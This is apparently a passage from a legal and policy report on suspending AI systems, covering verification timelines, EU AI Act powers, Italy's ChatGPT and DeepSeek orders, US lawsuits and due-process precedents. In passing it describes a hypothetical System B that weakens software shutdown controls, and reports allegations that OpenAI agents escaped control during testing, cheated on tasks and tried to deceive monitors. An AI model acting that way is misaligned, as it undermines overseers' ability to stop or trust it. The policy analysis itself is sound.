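EIA's *Nuclear reactor restart in Japan will likely displace natural gas electricity generation* (2026) cites Japanese estimates that that reactor could replace about 1.3 million tons of imported gas a year. At that rate, Japan needed about 18 million more tons of gas because this one reactor sat idle for nearly 14 years. Some of that delay was justified to avoid another Fukushima, but the years after the regulator was satisfied are harder to defend on safety grounds.

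The cases differ in ways that matter for AI:

| | Cruise | 737 MAX | Japan's reactors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did people know the cause? | Yes, for the car | They suspected it at first and soon confirmed it | Yes at Fukushima, but most other reactors had no known fault |
| Was there a test for the fix? | For the car, but not for the company's honesty | Yes, though investigators kept finding new failures to test | Not until July 2013 |
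| How long until return? | Never | 20 months | Over four years for the first reactor |
| What did the delay cost? | Unclear, since GM was already losing heavily | $20.7 billion for Boeing | About 1.3 million tons of gas a year for one large reactor |

System B is in a worse position than any of them, because nobody knows the cause of its fault and no test could fully confirm a repair. The history of the MAX also suggests that a careful investigation will uncover new faults and take longer than first estimated.

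### A model that is out of date in five months

An airliner may fly for 25 years, so a 20-month grounding takes up less than a tenth of its working life. Reactors last even longer, and under a Japanese law in force since June 2025, the years a reactor spends offline don't count towards its age limit. A suspended AI model can't make up the lost time later, because competing models and its own successors overtake it in the meantime.

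Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and Fable 5.2 in November, roughly 150 days later, with Fable 5.1 in between. When Lutnick's letter arrived on 12 June, Fable 5 therefore had about 147 days left before Fable 5.2. Different suspensions would have used up very different shares of them:

| Length of suspension | Fable 5 returns | Days left before Fable 5.2 | Share of the 147 days left |
|---|---|---|---|
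| 18 days, as happened | 30 June | 129 | 88% |
| Six weeks | 24 July | 105 | 71% |
| Eleven weeks | 28 August | 70 | 48% |
| Six months | 12 December | None | 0% |

By the end of a six-month suspension, Anthropic would already have been selling a better model than Fable 5. Some customers might still have wanted Fable 5, since older models often stay on sale and can be cheaper. But the suspension would have covered its whole time as Anthropic's best public model, so for most purposes it would have been a ban.

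A developer may give up well before then. Suppose, with invented figures, that repairing and testing a model like Fable 5 costs $30 million, and that the model earns a profit of $1 million a day until its successor arrives in 147 days. If the developer expects a six-week suspension, it can still earn $105 million afterwards, so the work is worth doing. If it expects a suspension of more than 117 days, it would earn less than the $30 million the work costs. It would then move its engineers to the next model, and nobody would find out what was wrong with the old one.

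The estimated five and a half months for verifying System B is longer than the time between the releases of Fable 5 and Fable 5.2, so a thorough investigation of a leading model may finish after a newer model has replaced it. Officials can reduce this problem by running verification steps in parallel and by allowing the system to return to limited use after the first good results.

### Progress towards a condition the developer can reach

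Repairs take different lengths of time, so no single number of days would suit every suspension. Ninety days would be far too long to fix System C's filter and might be too short to explain System A's blackout. Officials need a rule that allows for both short and long suspensions.

A suspension can reasonably last as long as verification is making steady progress towards a release condition that the developer can meet. Progress means that the verifier can answer a question it couldn't answer a month ago. Hours worked and meetings held don't count. Officials should publish the next step, who has to take it and when they expect it to be finished, even if they can't say when the whole process will end.

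The FAA did part of this. It repeatedly said that it was following "a thorough process, not a prescribed timeline", which alone would have given Boeing little reassurance. But it also published a list of the remaining tasks in July 2020 and a shorter one in October. These lists let anyone see that the work was progressing, although a much earlier list would have been useful.

Suppose officials suspend System B on 1 February because it weakens shutdown controls in software. By the end of the month, the verifier can reproduce the fault reliably. In March, the developer traces it to a batch of training examples and retrains the system. In April, the new version passes every trial in the common programming languages but still weakens shutdown controls in an older one that some banks use. The release date has slipped, but another month is reasonable because the developer and verifier know much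 more than they did in February and the next repair is obvious. Customers who don't use the older language might get System B back sooner under supervision.

In another version of this scenario, the developer has handed over everything officials asked for, but by April they haven't hired a verifier and nobody has looked at the material. This suspension has lasted just as long but is much harder to justify. System B may still be unsafe, so sending it straight back to power stations would be foolish. It would be better to hire a verifier at once and let System B return wherever customers' own engineers check its work.

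Officials could abuse the rule by adding a new requirement whenever the developer was about to meet the old ones. New requirements can be legitimate, as in 2019, when the FAA added work because it had found another risk. An official who adds a step before System B can return should have to show the evidence that made it necessary, and a change of mind about what "aligned" means shouldn't count as evidence.

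Verification can also stall when the verifier has run out of useful tests and the developer has no new explanation. More time won't help at that point, so officials have to choose between letting the system return with restrictions and banning it, based on the evidence they have.

Applying the rule to the three older cases gives different results. The MAX grounding mostly passes, because the delays led to repairs of real faults. It would be unfair to blame the Japanese regulator for eight reactors whose owners haven't applied to restart them, but the long waits after approval need another justification. The DMV's statement on Cruise doesn't give outsiders enough information to judge, because it leaves out the required steps and how the department would decide that it was satisfied.

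### Should safety depend on product cycles?

Many people will object that a successor due in November doesn't make a dangerous model safer. Boeing was losing $34 million a day while the MAX was grounded, but that wasn't why the FAA cleared the plane, and it would have been an indefensible reason. If a short commercial life entitled a model to a quick release, companies would have a reason to bring out new versions faster, and careful testers would always finish too late.

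The objection is right that officials should never accept weaker evidence of safety because a model will soon be out of date. They should instead start verification sooner, hire enough testers and make decisions within days of getting the results. If the evidence still can't arrive in time, they may keep the model off for the rest of its commercial life, as long as they can justify a ban. A ban would be easy to justify for a system that might black out another city, but almost impossible for a chatbot whose filter engineers could have repaired in three weeks.

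Short product cycles can make a long suspension easier for the developer to bear. Boeing had no better 737 to sell five months after the grounding, but an AI developer may well have a better model five months into a suspension. Officials should still check the new model for the same fault.

Most of the work on System B would carry over to the next version. The slow parts are finding the fault and working out how to test for it. Once the verifier has 30,000 good trials, it can run them on the next version in 20 hours, before the developer puts it on sale.

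## Existing legal powers to suspend an AI system

A government that wanted to suspend System B now, without a new statute or export controls, would have to rely on product safety, privacy and consumer protection laws. The EU is better placed than most because its AI Act includes powers to take a system or model off the market. But lawmakers have postponed some of the rules those powers depend on, and so far privacy regulators have done more to interrupt chatbots than the Act's enforcers have.

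### National authorities under the EU AI Act

Every EU country has market surveillance authorities, which check products that are already on sale. Under Article 79 of the EU AI Act, an authority with "sufficient reason" to think that an AI system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must evaluate whether the system complies with the Act. If it doesn't, the authority must give the company at most 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall it. If the company doesn't, the authority must restrict or prohibit the system.

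That measure is provisional. The authority must tell the Commission and the other member states what the breach is, how long the measure will last and what the company said in its defence. If none of them objects within three months, the measure counts as justified, and the other member states must restrict the system too. The deadline for objections is 30 days if the system does something the Act bans outright.

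Article 79 therefore requires both a risk and a breach, and few rules to breach are currently in force. According to a recital reproduced by Springlex, the procedure is for high-risk systems, prohibited systems and systems that violate transparency rules. System A would be high-risk because it controls an electricity supply. But the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act, entered into force in late July 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). It postpones the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for uses such as critical infrastructure, and until August 2028 for systems built into regulated products (Council of the EU, 2026). Most systems already in use by then will be exempt until their developers change the design significantly.

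If System A blacked out a European city this winter, officials would probably have to use electricity law instead. System C must tell its users that they are talking to a machine, but it can meet that requirement and still explain how to hack a bank.

The Act's outright bans are already in force, and since 2 December 2026 they have covered systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. A developer can break this rule without intending that use, if such material is a foreseeable result and the product lacks reasonable safeguards. The Act has no similar rule for a coding assistant that weakens off switches.

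### A system that follows the rules and is still dangerous

*Article 82*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers high-risk systems that comply with the EU AI Act but still endanger people or another public interest. The authority must require the company to remove the risk and may set a deadline. The Commission then reviews the measure and decides whether it was justified.

This would suit System A well, since its developer may have met every requirement of the Act even though forty people died. The authority would not need to know what caused the blackout, because EU product law defines a product that presents a risk as one with the potential to do harm beyond what is reasonable and acceptable. Article 82 doesn't mention withdrawal, but if nobody can find the fault, switching System A off may be the only way to remove the risk.

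The Article 82 power has been in force since August 2026, but it doesn't seem to apply to any systems yet, because the omnibus postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Even in 2028, it probably won't cover System B, because writing commercial software isn't on the list of high-risk uses.

### The Commission's powers over general-purpose models

System B probably runs on a general-purpose model, and the Commission supervises such models through its AI Office. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models, require repairs and fine developers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

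A case might start with an alert from the AI Office's scientific panel. The panel can issue one under Article 90 of the EU AI Act if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" across the EU. The alert must include facts and reasons. The Office can then request documents from the model's provider under Article 91, stating why it wants them and by when.

Under Article 92, the Office can test the model itself after consulting a board of member states. It may do so to check whether the developer has complied, if the documents aren't enough to tell, or to investigate a systemic risk (roughly, a danger from the most capable models that could affect the EU as a whole). It can ask for access to the source code, and the developer risks a fine for refusing. An alert from the panel is a typical reason to start testing, but the Office can start without one.

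*Article 93* then lets the Commission "request" measures where they are "necessary and appropriate". The Commission can ask the developer to reduce a systemic risk if the tests have caused "serious and substantiated concern". It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and for this the article sets no condition beyond "necessary and appropriate".

The Commission could argue that it may therefore order a recall without finding a breach. A developer would point to the recital quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, which presents recalls as a way to enforce the developer's obligations. The developer could add that it would be odd for the Commission to need serious and substantiated concern to ask for a repair, but less to remove the model. I would be surprised if a court let the Commission recall a model on weaker grounds than it needs to ask for a repair.

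A developer could sometimes breach EU law just by not verifying its model's alignment. The EU requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and its code of practice for them lists loss of control as one of those risks. If System B's developer had never tested for loss of control, the Commission could act on the missing assessment. If the developer had tested carefully and the results were inconclusive, the Commission would have the much harder task of arguing that the developer's precautions were too weak.

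Article 93 sets no maximum length for a restriction and doesn't require a condition for lifting it, so the Commission could impose an open-ended suspension. It could also accept binding promises from the developer and close the case. A developer that ignored a request would face a fine. For a company with €40 billion in annual turnover, the maximum would be €1.2 billion, which a very profitable company might conceivably pay to stay on the market.

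The omnibus left Articles 79, 82 and 90 to 93 unchanged, but it gave the AI Office, rather than national authorities, sole charge of most systems whose developer also built the underlying model. This would include System B if one company made both the system and its model. Critical infrastructure is an exception, so System A stays with national authorities. The Office can order corrective action and impose penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily income for each day the company doesn't comply. Before finding a breach, the Office must send the company its preliminary findings, and the company has a right to see the file.

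A national authority worried about System B can ask the AI Office to step in, but the Office has up to four months to say whether it will. By comparison, Fable 5 was Anthropic's best public model for only about five months.

The European Commission calls technical discussions with developers its "first tool of choice" and plans to use formal powers where they fall short. By early December 2026, there was no public sign that it had restricted, withdrawn or recalled a model under the AI Act. In January, it opened a formal investigation into X over sexual images made with the chatbot Grok, but it used a different law, the Digital Services Act (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

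### How Italy suspended ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, suspended ChatGPT before the AI Act became law. On 30 March 2023, it ordered OpenAI to immediately stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which lets regulators limit or ban the processing of personal data. ChatGPT can't answer people without processing what they type, so OpenAI blocked Italian users the next day.

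The Garante gave four main reasons. OpenAI hadn't told people how it used their data, and it seemed to have no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models. ChatGPT also produced false information about real people, and nothing stopped young children from using it. Ten days before the Garante acted, a bug had exposed some users' conversation titles and payment details.

The first order gave few details about how ChatGPT could return. OpenAI had 20 days to report how it was addressing the problems. After talks with the company, the Garante published a list of conditions on 11 April, most of them due by the end of the month. OpenAI had to explain its use of data, choose a proper legal basis for training, and let people object to that use. It also had to let them correct false statements about themselves, or have the data erased if correcting it was technically impossible. Returning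 users would have to confirm their age.

ChatGPT came back on 28 April, four weeks after it went offline, with some conditions still outstanding. The Garante had given OpenAI until 31 May to submit a plan for stronger age checks and until 30 September to introduce them. This was sensible because OpenAI could build the age-check system while people used ChatGPT, and the Garante could have restored the block if OpenAI failed to build it.

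Italy's suspension of ChatGPT disrupted programmers' work even in 2023. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared programmers in Italy with programmers elsewhere in Europe. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Use of tools to bypass internet blocks rose, which probably explains part of the recovery.

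The legal dispute lasted longer than the suspension. In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate, saying it was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the period concerned. A court in Rome put the fine on hold in March 2025 and annulled it a year later. By then, ChatGPT had been back in Italy for almost three years, so the ruling came too late to help users who had lost access in April 2023.

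### DeepSeek said Italian law didn't apply

On 28 January 2025 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, asked the two companies behind the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek what personal data they collected, where they stored it and whether they used it for training. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante called the answer completely insufficient, and on 30 January it ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data.

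The Garante does not appear to have lifted that order in the 22 months since. DeepSeek has, however, cooperated with Italy's competition authority. In January 2026 the authority closed a case about DeepSeek's warnings that its answers might be false, after the company made binding promises to improve those warnings.

The Garante issued orders against both chatbots under the same law. OpenAI wanted to return, accepted the Garante's authority and had a list of requirements to meet. DeepSeek denied that the Garante had any authority over it, so there was little to negotiate. A conditional suspension can last indefinitely if the developer won't supply evidence, and the developer then bears much of the blame for its length.

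Neither order concerned alignment. ChatGPT's false statements about people were failures of reliability, and the Garante required OpenAI only to give people a remedy, not to stop the statements. If a regulator had suspended System B on these grounds, its developer could have brought it back with a better privacy notice, even though the system was still weakening off switches.

### The Federal Trade Commission

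In the US, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Axios reported later that month that the FTC was also demanding testimony from Anthropic's executives. These demands don't restrict any model. To stop a practice, the FTC has to issue an order through its own hearing process, persuade a federal judge to grant an injunction, or reach a settlement.

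The FTC would need to show that the developer's practice was unfair or deceptive under the statute. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. A practice is deceptive if it misleads consumers about something that matters to them. If System B's developer had advertised that its assistant never touches safety controls, the several hundred weakened programs would be strong evidence of deception. If the developer had promised nothing, the FTC would have to prove unfairness, including that the likely injury outweighed the benefits.

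The FTC has stopped companies from using AI before. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed not to use facial recognition for surveillance for five years, after its system wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. But in December 2025 the FTC cancelled its order against Rytr, an AI writing tool that people could use to produce fake reviews, reasoning that the potential for misuse didn't make the service unlawful. By that reasoning, the mere possibility that System B is misaligned wouldn't be enough to justify suspending it.

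### California's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment and lacked proper oversight when it tested models it knew were dangerous, while assuring the public that the tests were strictly controlled. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

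Bonta is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. He wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and end the nuisance. He is also asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, restitution, and any profits from the violations.

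An order on those terms could limit how OpenAI runs its models, mainly inside the company. For example, a judge might forbid OpenAI from testing hacking agents without better isolation and monitoring. None of the requested orders Xinhua describes would take ChatGPT away from customers, and the complaint acknowledges that OpenAI puts safeguards on its public models.

The complaint comes closer to alleging misalignment than anything the government published about Fable 5. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes Bonta as saying that OpenAI's models "fail to follow instructions, cheat on tasks" and try to deceive their monitors. That behaviour isn't itself illegal, but it is evidence for what Bonta still has to prove, which is that OpenAI misled people or endangered the public.

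OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. That is partly fair, since Anthropic's models have broken into real systems too. But if Bonta can prove the allegation that OpenAI concealed most of its incidents, this reply would be a poor answer to it.

Bonta may be able to get an early injunction more easily than a private plaintiff. When a government body sues under a statute that provides for injunctions and is reasonably likely to win, California courts presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The defendant can rebut this by showing it would suffer grave or irreparable harm, and a company facing the shutdown of its main product could probably show that.

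Four advocacy groups filed a broader suit in the same court on 12 November, against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. According to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026), they want the court to halt further development. That would pause development rather than suspend deployed systems. The groups also rely on the Unfair Competition Law, which requires private plaintiffs to show that they lost money or property.

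Other demands have been much narrower. In January 2026, Bonta sent a letter demanding that xAI, the developer of Grok, stop the creation of illegal sexual images. A woman whose stalker used ChatGPT has asked a court to stop it from providing therapy, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*. Judges may find such requests easier to grant because they can prohibit one function without depriving millions of people of the others.

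### Britain and China

Britain has no general AI statute, and AISI can't order anyone to fix the faults it finds. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the privacy regulator, can order a company to stop processing personal data, as the Garante did. In October 2023 the ICO issued a preliminary notice against Snap, the company behind Snapchat, because Snap might not have properly assessed the privacy risks of its chatbot, My AI. A final notice could have kept My AI from British users until Snap had adequately assessed those risks. Snap revised its assessment, and the ICO closed the case in May 2024 without suspending My AI.

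The Snap case is an unusually close precedent for suspending a system until someone has checked it. The regulator didn't need to show that My AI had hurt anyone, because privacy law requires a company to assess serious risks before it starts processing personal data. But Snap only had to do that assessment properly, not prove that My AI was safe.

China's powers are broader. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, let officials suspend a service if the provider refuses to correct a violation or the violation is serious. Services that could influence public opinion also need a security assessment. Separate rules on AI-generated media let officials who find a relatively large "information security risk" require a provider to suspend services, apparently without having to find a violation.

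That power would be useful against System B. But the *Interim Measures* also require generated content to uphold "core socialist values", so a Chinese official can treat a chatbot's political answers as a safety problem. A power that requires only a vaguely defined risk is easy to abuse politically in this way.

### Is doubt about alignment enough?

None of these laws makes failure to verify alignment a sufficient ground by itself. Officials need a breach, a risk or both:

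| Power | Is a breach necessary? | Is a risk necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 79 | Yes | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 82 | No | Yes, from a high-risk system |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | Disputable for a recall | Serious concern for a repair, unclear for a recall |
| EU and British privacy law | Yes, though regulators can act early on a suspected one | Not always |
| FTC | Yes, an unfair or deceptive practice | Likely injury, if the claim is unfairness |
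| California's suit | Yes, an unlawful practice or a public nuisance | Danger to the public, for the nuisance claim |
| China's rules on AI-generated media | Apparently not | Yes |

Evidence of misalignment could help establish a risk under several of these laws. Reviewers who found that System B weakens shutdown controls could report this to the AI Office or Bonta. Reporting only that nobody has verified System B would not give either of them grounds to act, unless the law had required its developer to make a particular assessment.

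Requiring officials to show a breach or a risk prevents them from suspending leading models at will. Some people will think this requirement leaves a dangerous gap, since a badly misaligned system might break no rule until it caused a disaster.

The more serious problem is that officials may pick whichever law is fastest and then be limited to its remedies. A privacy regulator can demand an age check, and a consumer protection agency can demand honest advertising, but neither is well placed to require that System B leave shutdown controls alone in 30,000 trials, the only condition that would address the reason for suspending it.

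## Fair procedure when a suspension has no end date

Officials who choose a suitable law can still lose in court if they use it unfairly. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the federal government to deprive anyone, including a company, of property "without due process of law". Due process normally requires notice and some kind of hearing before the government acts. In an emergency, officials may act first, but they then owe the company a prompt hearing. If an order has no end date, they can easily keep postponing that hearing.

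### Acting first and hearing the company later

The U.S. Supreme Court's *North American Cold Storage Company v. City of Chicago* (1908) concerned 47 barrels of poultry that Chicago's food inspectors decided had gone bad. They told the warehouse storing the poultry to hand it over for destruction. The warehouse refused, arguing that the city had to hold a hearing first and had time for one because the poultry was in cold storage. The Court sided with the city, since people might die from eating bad food. But the owner could sue afterwards, and the officials would then have to convince a jury that the poultry had been unfit to eat.

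The inspectors had also stopped all business at the warehouse, which usually held about $2 million worth of goods, until it complied. The Court said this seemed "arbitrary and wholly indefensible". A government that suspends System B would likewise be unwise to shut down the developer's other products to make the developer cooperate.

A more recent case concerned coal mines. In 1972, a dam made of coal waste collapsed near Buffalo Creek in West Virginia, killing 124 people and leaving 4,000 homeless. Congress later told federal inspectors to order a stop to any mining that put the public in imminent danger. A lower court blocked these orders because it thought the criteria for issuing them were too subjective. Inspectors had issued three against one company, which lost a lot of money before it got them overturned.

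In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision. It found the criteria specific enough to control the inspectors and took the three overturned orders as a sign that the appeals worked, though a pattern of abuse might have changed its mind. The law also limited the harm from mistakes. A mine could ask for temporary relief and get an answer within five days, and an order lapsed after 30 days unless the government held a public hearing at or near the mine.

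A law on AI could copy those deadlines, but "imminent danger" is harder to define for a system like System B. Under the mining law, a danger is imminent, roughly, if it could be expected to hurt people before anyone could fix it. Several hundred programs with weakened off switches might meet a similar test if some of them control dangerous machinery. System B would not meet it merely because nobody has verified its alignment.

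### What hearing is System B's developer owed?

American judges usually decide how much process someone is owed by weighing the three factors in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 case about a man who lost his disability benefits. The factors are the private interest at stake; the risk of a mistake, and how much that risk would fall with better procedures; and the government's interest, including the cost of those procedures. The Court ruled that the government could stop the benefits without first holding a hearing with witnesses.

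System B's developer has a large private interest, because a suspension cuts off its income and may drive its customers to a competitor for good. A company's income matters less than a disabled person's, and even Eldridge had no right to a full hearing before his disability benefits stopped. But wrongly withheld benefits can be paid later, whereas a developer can't recover the lost time if its model is suspended for most of its commercial life.

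The risk of a mistake depends on what officials claim. They have the programs, so they can check that System B weakened the controls, but they could more easily be wrong about why it did so. Perhaps many customers had asked for simpler code, and System B removed safety checks while simplifying it. The developer might be able to show this in an afternoon.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how useful it can be for officials to talk with a developer before acting against it. The California judge who ruled for Anthropic in August also found that the government had denied the company due process. The Pentagon had feared that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation, but undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the military had deployed it. Officials could have learned this by asking Anthropic. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's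 Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

The government has a strong interest in stopping System B, since someone may need one of those off switches tomorrow. But System B has not hurt anyone, and waiting two more days would probably add little danger. Officials could send the developer their evidence, order it to preserve its logs, and give it two days to reply. If they learned that System B was attacking other companies' computers, they could suspend it at once.

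They could also suspend System A without notice, because it might cut off the power again that night. For System B, 90 minutes' notice and a vague warning, as an Anthropic source remembered from June, would not be enough. The developer needs enough detail to say what is wrong with the accusation.

### Fifteen days for a horse trainer, ninety for a banker

A hearing before a suspension matters less if a full hearing follows soon after. Two Supreme Court cases help show how soon it must follow.

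In June 1976, a horse called Be Alert finished second in a harness race in New York, and a urine test found that it had been drugged. State officials suspended its trainer, John Barchi, for 15 days, although he had denied knowing about the drug and passed two lie-detector tests. Under New York law, he was entitled to a hearing, but the law set no date for it and gave officials up to 30 days afterward to decide. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that the test result justified suspending Barchi before a hearing. But it held the suspension unconstitutional because, without a prompt hearing, he might well have served all 15 days before the state had to prove anything.

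The U.S. Supreme Court reached the opposite result in *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation v. Mallen* (1988). The FDIC, which insures bank deposits, suspended an Iowa bank president after a grand jury charged him with making false statements to the agency. By law, it had to hold a hearing within 30 days of his request and decide within another 60, so he could wait 90 days for a decision. The Court ruled that a 90-day wait would not always be too long.

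The Court judged a delay by how much it harmed the suspended person, why the government needed the time, and how likely the suspension was to be a mistake. The grand jury's charge was perhaps the most important fact, because an independent body had already found good reason to suspect the banker. The Court also thought a rushed decision could hurt both him and the public.

By default, System B's developer has no equivalent of the grand jury. If the reviewers who found the weakened controls work for the department that issued the order, their report is only the department's opinion. If an independent evaluator reproduced the fault, a mistake would be much less likely and a 90-day wait would be easier to defend.

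Ninety days is still a long time for an AI model. It would have used up 61% of the 147 days Fable 5 had left when Lutnick's letter arrived. The FDIC had planned to move faster, with a hearing after 19 days and a written decision within 30 more. Those 49 days would have been a third of Fable 5's remaining time, a more reasonable limit for a product that ages so quickly.

### When an emergency order gets old

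An emergency order that was lawful on the first day can become unlawful if officials never hold a hearing or look for more evidence. The Court warned in *Mallen* that an unjustified delay eventually violates the Constitution. Similarly, it said in *Chastleton Corporation v. Sinclair*, a 1924 case about rent control in Washington, D.C., that a law that depends on an emergency may stop being valid when the emergency ends.

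The same can happen when the evidence behind a suspension no longer holds. In *Gilbert v. Homar* (1997), a state university had suspended a campus police officer without pay after his arrest on drug charges. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the arrest and charges made a hearing before the suspension unnecessary. But prosecutors dropped the charges within days, and the officer then waited more than two weeks for a hearing. The Court noted that the risk of a mistake rose substantially once the charges were dropped, and it sent the case back to a lower court to decide whether the wait was too long.

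Suppose officials suspend System B on 1 February because of the several hundred programs. By 1 May, they have held no hearing and run no tests, and the developer has lost three months of sales. Officials can no longer say they had no time for a hearing, and they know no more about the likelihood of a mistake than they did in February. All three *Mathews* factors now favour the developer more than they did at the start, even though System B may be just as dangerous.

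A suspension order isn't unlawful just because it has lasted a long time. If independent testers had reproduced the fault in April, the government's case would be stronger in May than it was in February. A judge who found that officials had waited too long might order a quick hearing instead of immediately letting customers use System B again. The hearing would usually be the safer remedy, as long as the judge set a date for it.

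No court appears to have applied these cases to a suspended AI system. A judge might give officials more time than the FDIC had, because investigating a model is harder than deciding whether an indicted banker should return to work. That difficulty would support a long investigation, but it would be a poor reason to delay the first hearing, where officials only have to defend the evidence they used to suspend the system.

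### Evidence that the developer may not see

A hearing is of little use to a company that doesn't know the evidence against it, and governments often say that national security prevents them from disclosing it. The leading American case is *Ralls v CFIUS* (2014). In March 2012 Ralls, an American company with two Chinese owners, bought four companies that planned to build wind farms in Oregon. A government committee that reviews foreign investments stopped construction after deciding that the purchase threatened national security. The President then ordered Ralls to sell the companies. Neither the committee nor the President showed Ralls any evidence, and the statute barred courts from reviewing the President's actions or findings.

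The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., heard the case anyway, because Ralls was challenging the procedure under the Constitution. The court ruled for Ralls. According to the National Law Review, the government had to tell Ralls about the official action, give it "access to the unclassified information" behind the decision, and let it reply. The government could keep classified evidence secret, and JD Supra calls the ruling narrow because it let Ralls respond but not challenge the final decision.

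Ralls's position was stronger because it had already bought the wind farms. By the same logic, a developer whose system is already on sale probably has a better claim than one still waiting for permission to release it.

Officials should rarely need secret evidence to show that System B is misaligned, because most of the evidence would be programs it wrote and records its developer already holds. Officials might have a better reason for secrecy if a spy had told them that a foreign government was exploiting the weakened controls. Even if they keep the test questions secret until the tests are over, they can disclose earlier failures and explain how the tests work.

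The rule in *Ralls* leaves a serious gap when the most important evidence is classified, because the developer may receive many press articles but nothing it can usefully rebut. A judge should read the classified evidence, and a lawyer with a security clearance could argue the developer's side without passing the details on. The public also needs some explanation. Just Security suggested that the Commerce Department could end speculation about its motives in June by publishing guidance on the threat and the steps needed to remove it. Officials could publish this guidance without revealing how to carry out an attack.

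### How export control law limits the courts

An agency can make a bad decision even after a fair hearing. Under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), a federal judge can normally overturn an agency's decision if it is arbitrary. But the Export Control Reform Act, the legal basis for the June order, exempts most decisions made under it from the APA's rules on judicial review. A developer suspended under that law can't use the APA to argue that officials misread the evidence.

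The developer could still bring constitutional claims, as in *Ralls*. Lawfare also cites *Webster v. Doe* (1988), in which the Supreme Court allowed such claims unless Congress clearly meant to exclude them. The developer could also argue that officials had acted entirely outside the powers Congress gave them. In 2025 the Supreme Court called that kind of claim "essentially a Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football that seldom works. Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued over the June order, would probably have had to make a similar claim.

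The government can reply that judges know little about foreign intelligence services and may take months over a decision that has to be made tonight. That is a reasonable argument for letting an emergency order take effect before a judge sees it, but it is much less persuasive once the order has lasted three months. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, criticises the June order for relying on powers that weren't designed for advanced AI and giving Anthropic no due process, and argues that Congress should fix this even if the order was justified.

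Review also has to be fast. In Anthropic's Pentagon case, the D.C. Circuit refused in April to pause the Pentagon's decision, although the judges thought the company would probably "suffer some irreparable harm" in the meantime. They promised to work quickly, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). The court ruled in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) on 25 September, more than five months later. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who wrote the *Ralls* opinion, dissented.

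When the wait is that long, a suspended developer may care more about whether a judge pauses the order in the first two weeks than about who eventually wins the case.

### Must the government pay for the lost business?

The Fifth Amendment also requires the government to compensate owners when it takes private property for public use. System B's developer could argue that a suspension is a taking if it destroys the system's value.

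The closest precedent is *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), a land-use case. In the early 1980s, a planning agency banned almost all building on some land around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it worked out how to protect the lake. The landowners argued that a complete ban is always a taking, even if it is temporary. The Supreme Court rejected that rule, preferring to consider the owners' losses, their reasonable expectations, and the nature of the government's action. But it suggested that judges should be especially sceptical of bans that last more than a year.

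One of the Court's reasons was that land recovers its value when a ban ends. A model suspended for 32 months would recover very little of its value, so System B's developer has a better argument on this point than the landowners did.

The government has good replies to a claim for compensation. The developer keeps the weights and can use what it learned to build a successor. The Supreme Court said in *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992) that people who own commercial goods should expect that new rules might make those goods worthless. Governments have also long been able to stop dangerous uses of property without paying compensation. The owner of the 47 barrels of poultry in Chicago had a claim only if the poultry had been fit to eat.

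The developer would probably lose a takings claim if System B was dangerous. It would have a better chance if the system was harmless and stayed off for more than a year because officials never hired a tester. Even then, it would win only money. As the Court explained in *Hodel*, a taking is unconstitutional only if the owner can't get compensation, so a takings claim is a poor way to get System B back into service.

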